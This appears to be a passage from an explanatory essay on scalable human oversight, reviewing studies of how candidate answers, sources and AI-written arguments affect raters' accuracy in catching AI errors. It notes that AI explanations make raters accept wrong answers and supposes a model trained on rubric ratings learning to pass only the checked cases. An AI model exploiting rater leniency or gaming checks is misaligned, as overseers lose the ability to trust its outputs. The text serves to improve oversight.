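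The study used only 12 houses, however, and no group worked without the model's help. The weights are also only as good as the model that produced them. For one expensive house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and when Le and colleagues asked a second set of people to explain their choices, all of them chose medium.

The larger obstacle for AI oversight is obtaining the likelihoods. The house-price model could get them by counting features in past sales, but nobody has a comparable record of how often explanations of wrong holiday-pay programs cite the company's policy. A language model could provide such figures, but the overseer would then have to decide whether to believe them too.

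### Showing several answers

A cruder method is to show people the system's most likely answers side by side, each with a short explanation. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using GPT-5-mini's top two answers on questions where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

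A larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found a worse result. It collected ratings from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Some people saw three candidate answers in random order, with the model's confidence hidden so that they would not simply defer to the answer it rated most likely. The researchers took the most common of three people's answers to each question. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without the candidate answers to 20.6% with them. On questions the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points, so overall accuracy barely changed.

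Showing people the right answer among several candidates was not enough to get them to pick it. When the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who picked a candidate picked the right one in a set of questions about deceptive AI models, and 16% did in a set about values. Part of the drop relative to unassisted people may have other causes, because that comparison was observational. Still, the drop makes sense if each explanation argues only for its own answer, because a reader of three such explanations doesn't learn what would be surprising if one of the answers were wrong. The house buyers' display, by contrast, included the evidence against each option.

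### Showing sources instead of a verdict

Another approach gives people the material for a judgment and leaves out the AI system's argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. Overall, an AI fact-checker did this better than people. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60% of the time, and unassisted people did better. The researchers therefore focused on those sentences and compared one unassisted group with nine others, which saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

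Only the display of the fact-checker's search results with the quotations it had selected significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. The table compares this display with one that added the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts. The 45% is an estimate from that group's overall accuracy.

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
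| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | about 0.95 | about −0.60 |

Showing people sources helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Adding the argument and verdict undid most of that improvement and made people much more willing to agree. Showing two opposing write-ups, a kind of one-round debate, neither caused over-reliance nor helped.

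People relied too much on the AI's verdicts despite repeated warnings that the output could mislead them. In a repeat of the experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

The benefit of sources also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted people from the same pool were right about 74% of the time on these sentences, and sources no longer made a significant difference. Showing everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered accuracy to 70%. So sources may mainly replace skills that practised raters already have. Every form of assistance also slowed people down, and search results alone slowed them most.

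Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared sources and arguments more directly in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They gave 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could read the whole article, a second saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an AI-written explanation, which usually defended the answer. The percentages in the table are approximate because they are derived from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate.

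| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 | 25 |

Discriminability was nearly the same in all three groups. The explanations may have contained enough information to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they made people so lenient that they accepted most of the wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, at 81% to 86%, because most of the answers were correct. An overseer who expects few errors and needs speed might reasonably choose the explanations, but one who is looking for rare, serious errors should not.

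The two experiments had different results on whether sources improve discriminability, but they also made different comparisons. Jain and colleagues compared giving people sources with giving them no help, while everyone in Irons and colleagues' experiment had some information about the article. In both experiments, an argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it.

Sources help only if people read them. People seem more likely to read sources on the same page, as in Warren and colleagues' experiment, than sources behind links, as in Kim and colleagues'.

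### Changing the rating task

Developers who collect ratings control the task as well as the display, so they could require people to do some work before rating. The best-tested version asks people for their own answer before they see the AI system's recommendation. Miller describes a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this and similar measures slightly reduced reliance on wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve performance. Le and colleagues summarise studies of radiologists in which those who decided first made less use of the AI's advice, even when it was more accurate than they were. Deciding first seems to make people more cautious about AI advice, more than it helps them tell good advice from bad.

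Participants in the 2021 study also liked these measures least. But when Miller asked an audience of over 100 whether they would rather have a friend who gives them answers or one who questions their answers, only three chose the friend who gives answers.

Another version breaks the task into parts and has the person answer the ones the AI system is unsure about. Xu and colleagues found that this helped with questions that divide naturally, such as looking up several facts, but made no difference to detecting deception. They suggest this is because the parts concerned what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who worked this way became worse at catching the model's errors. Their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, the system had already filled in 96% of the parts,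 so people were mostly reviewing its answers again.

Mixing known wrong answers into raters' work has so far only been proposed as a way to improve their judgment. Irons and colleagues made suitable wrong answers by asking a model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and editing them to match the format and detail of the correct ones, so that people could not spot them by appearance. They used these answers only to measure people's judgments. A developer could do the same with raters, and add known correct answers to estimate each rater's d'. But this takes many ratings. If a rater accepts 30% of 50 planted wrong answers, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 43%.

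Planted answers could also let raters practice telling right answers from wrong ones, with feedback. This can work only if right and wrong answers differ in a way raters can notice. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, immediate feedback did not help people tell human-written text from AI-written text.

Another proposal is to give raters a rubric that lists discriminating features. For example, the rubric could have the rater work out the pay of three employees who changed their hours, rather than judge whether the explanation is clear and complete. Whoever writes it has to know where payroll programs usually go wrong. Suppose that a wrong program miscalculates the pay of 5 employees out of 50, and that all 5 are among the 8 who changed their hours. Checking 3 of those 8 at random would expose the error 98% of the time, compared with 28% for checking 3 of all 50 at random.

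If developers train the system on ratings from this rubric, it may learn to calculate pay correctly for employees who changed their hours while still making mistakes for others. The rubric would approve those programs every time. Checking employees chosen at random from the whole staff would still catch 28% of programs with five errors, wherever the errors were. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states the general condition that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a conflict, however the model answers. Developers could therefore keep some random checks and choose which employees to check only after the program is finished.
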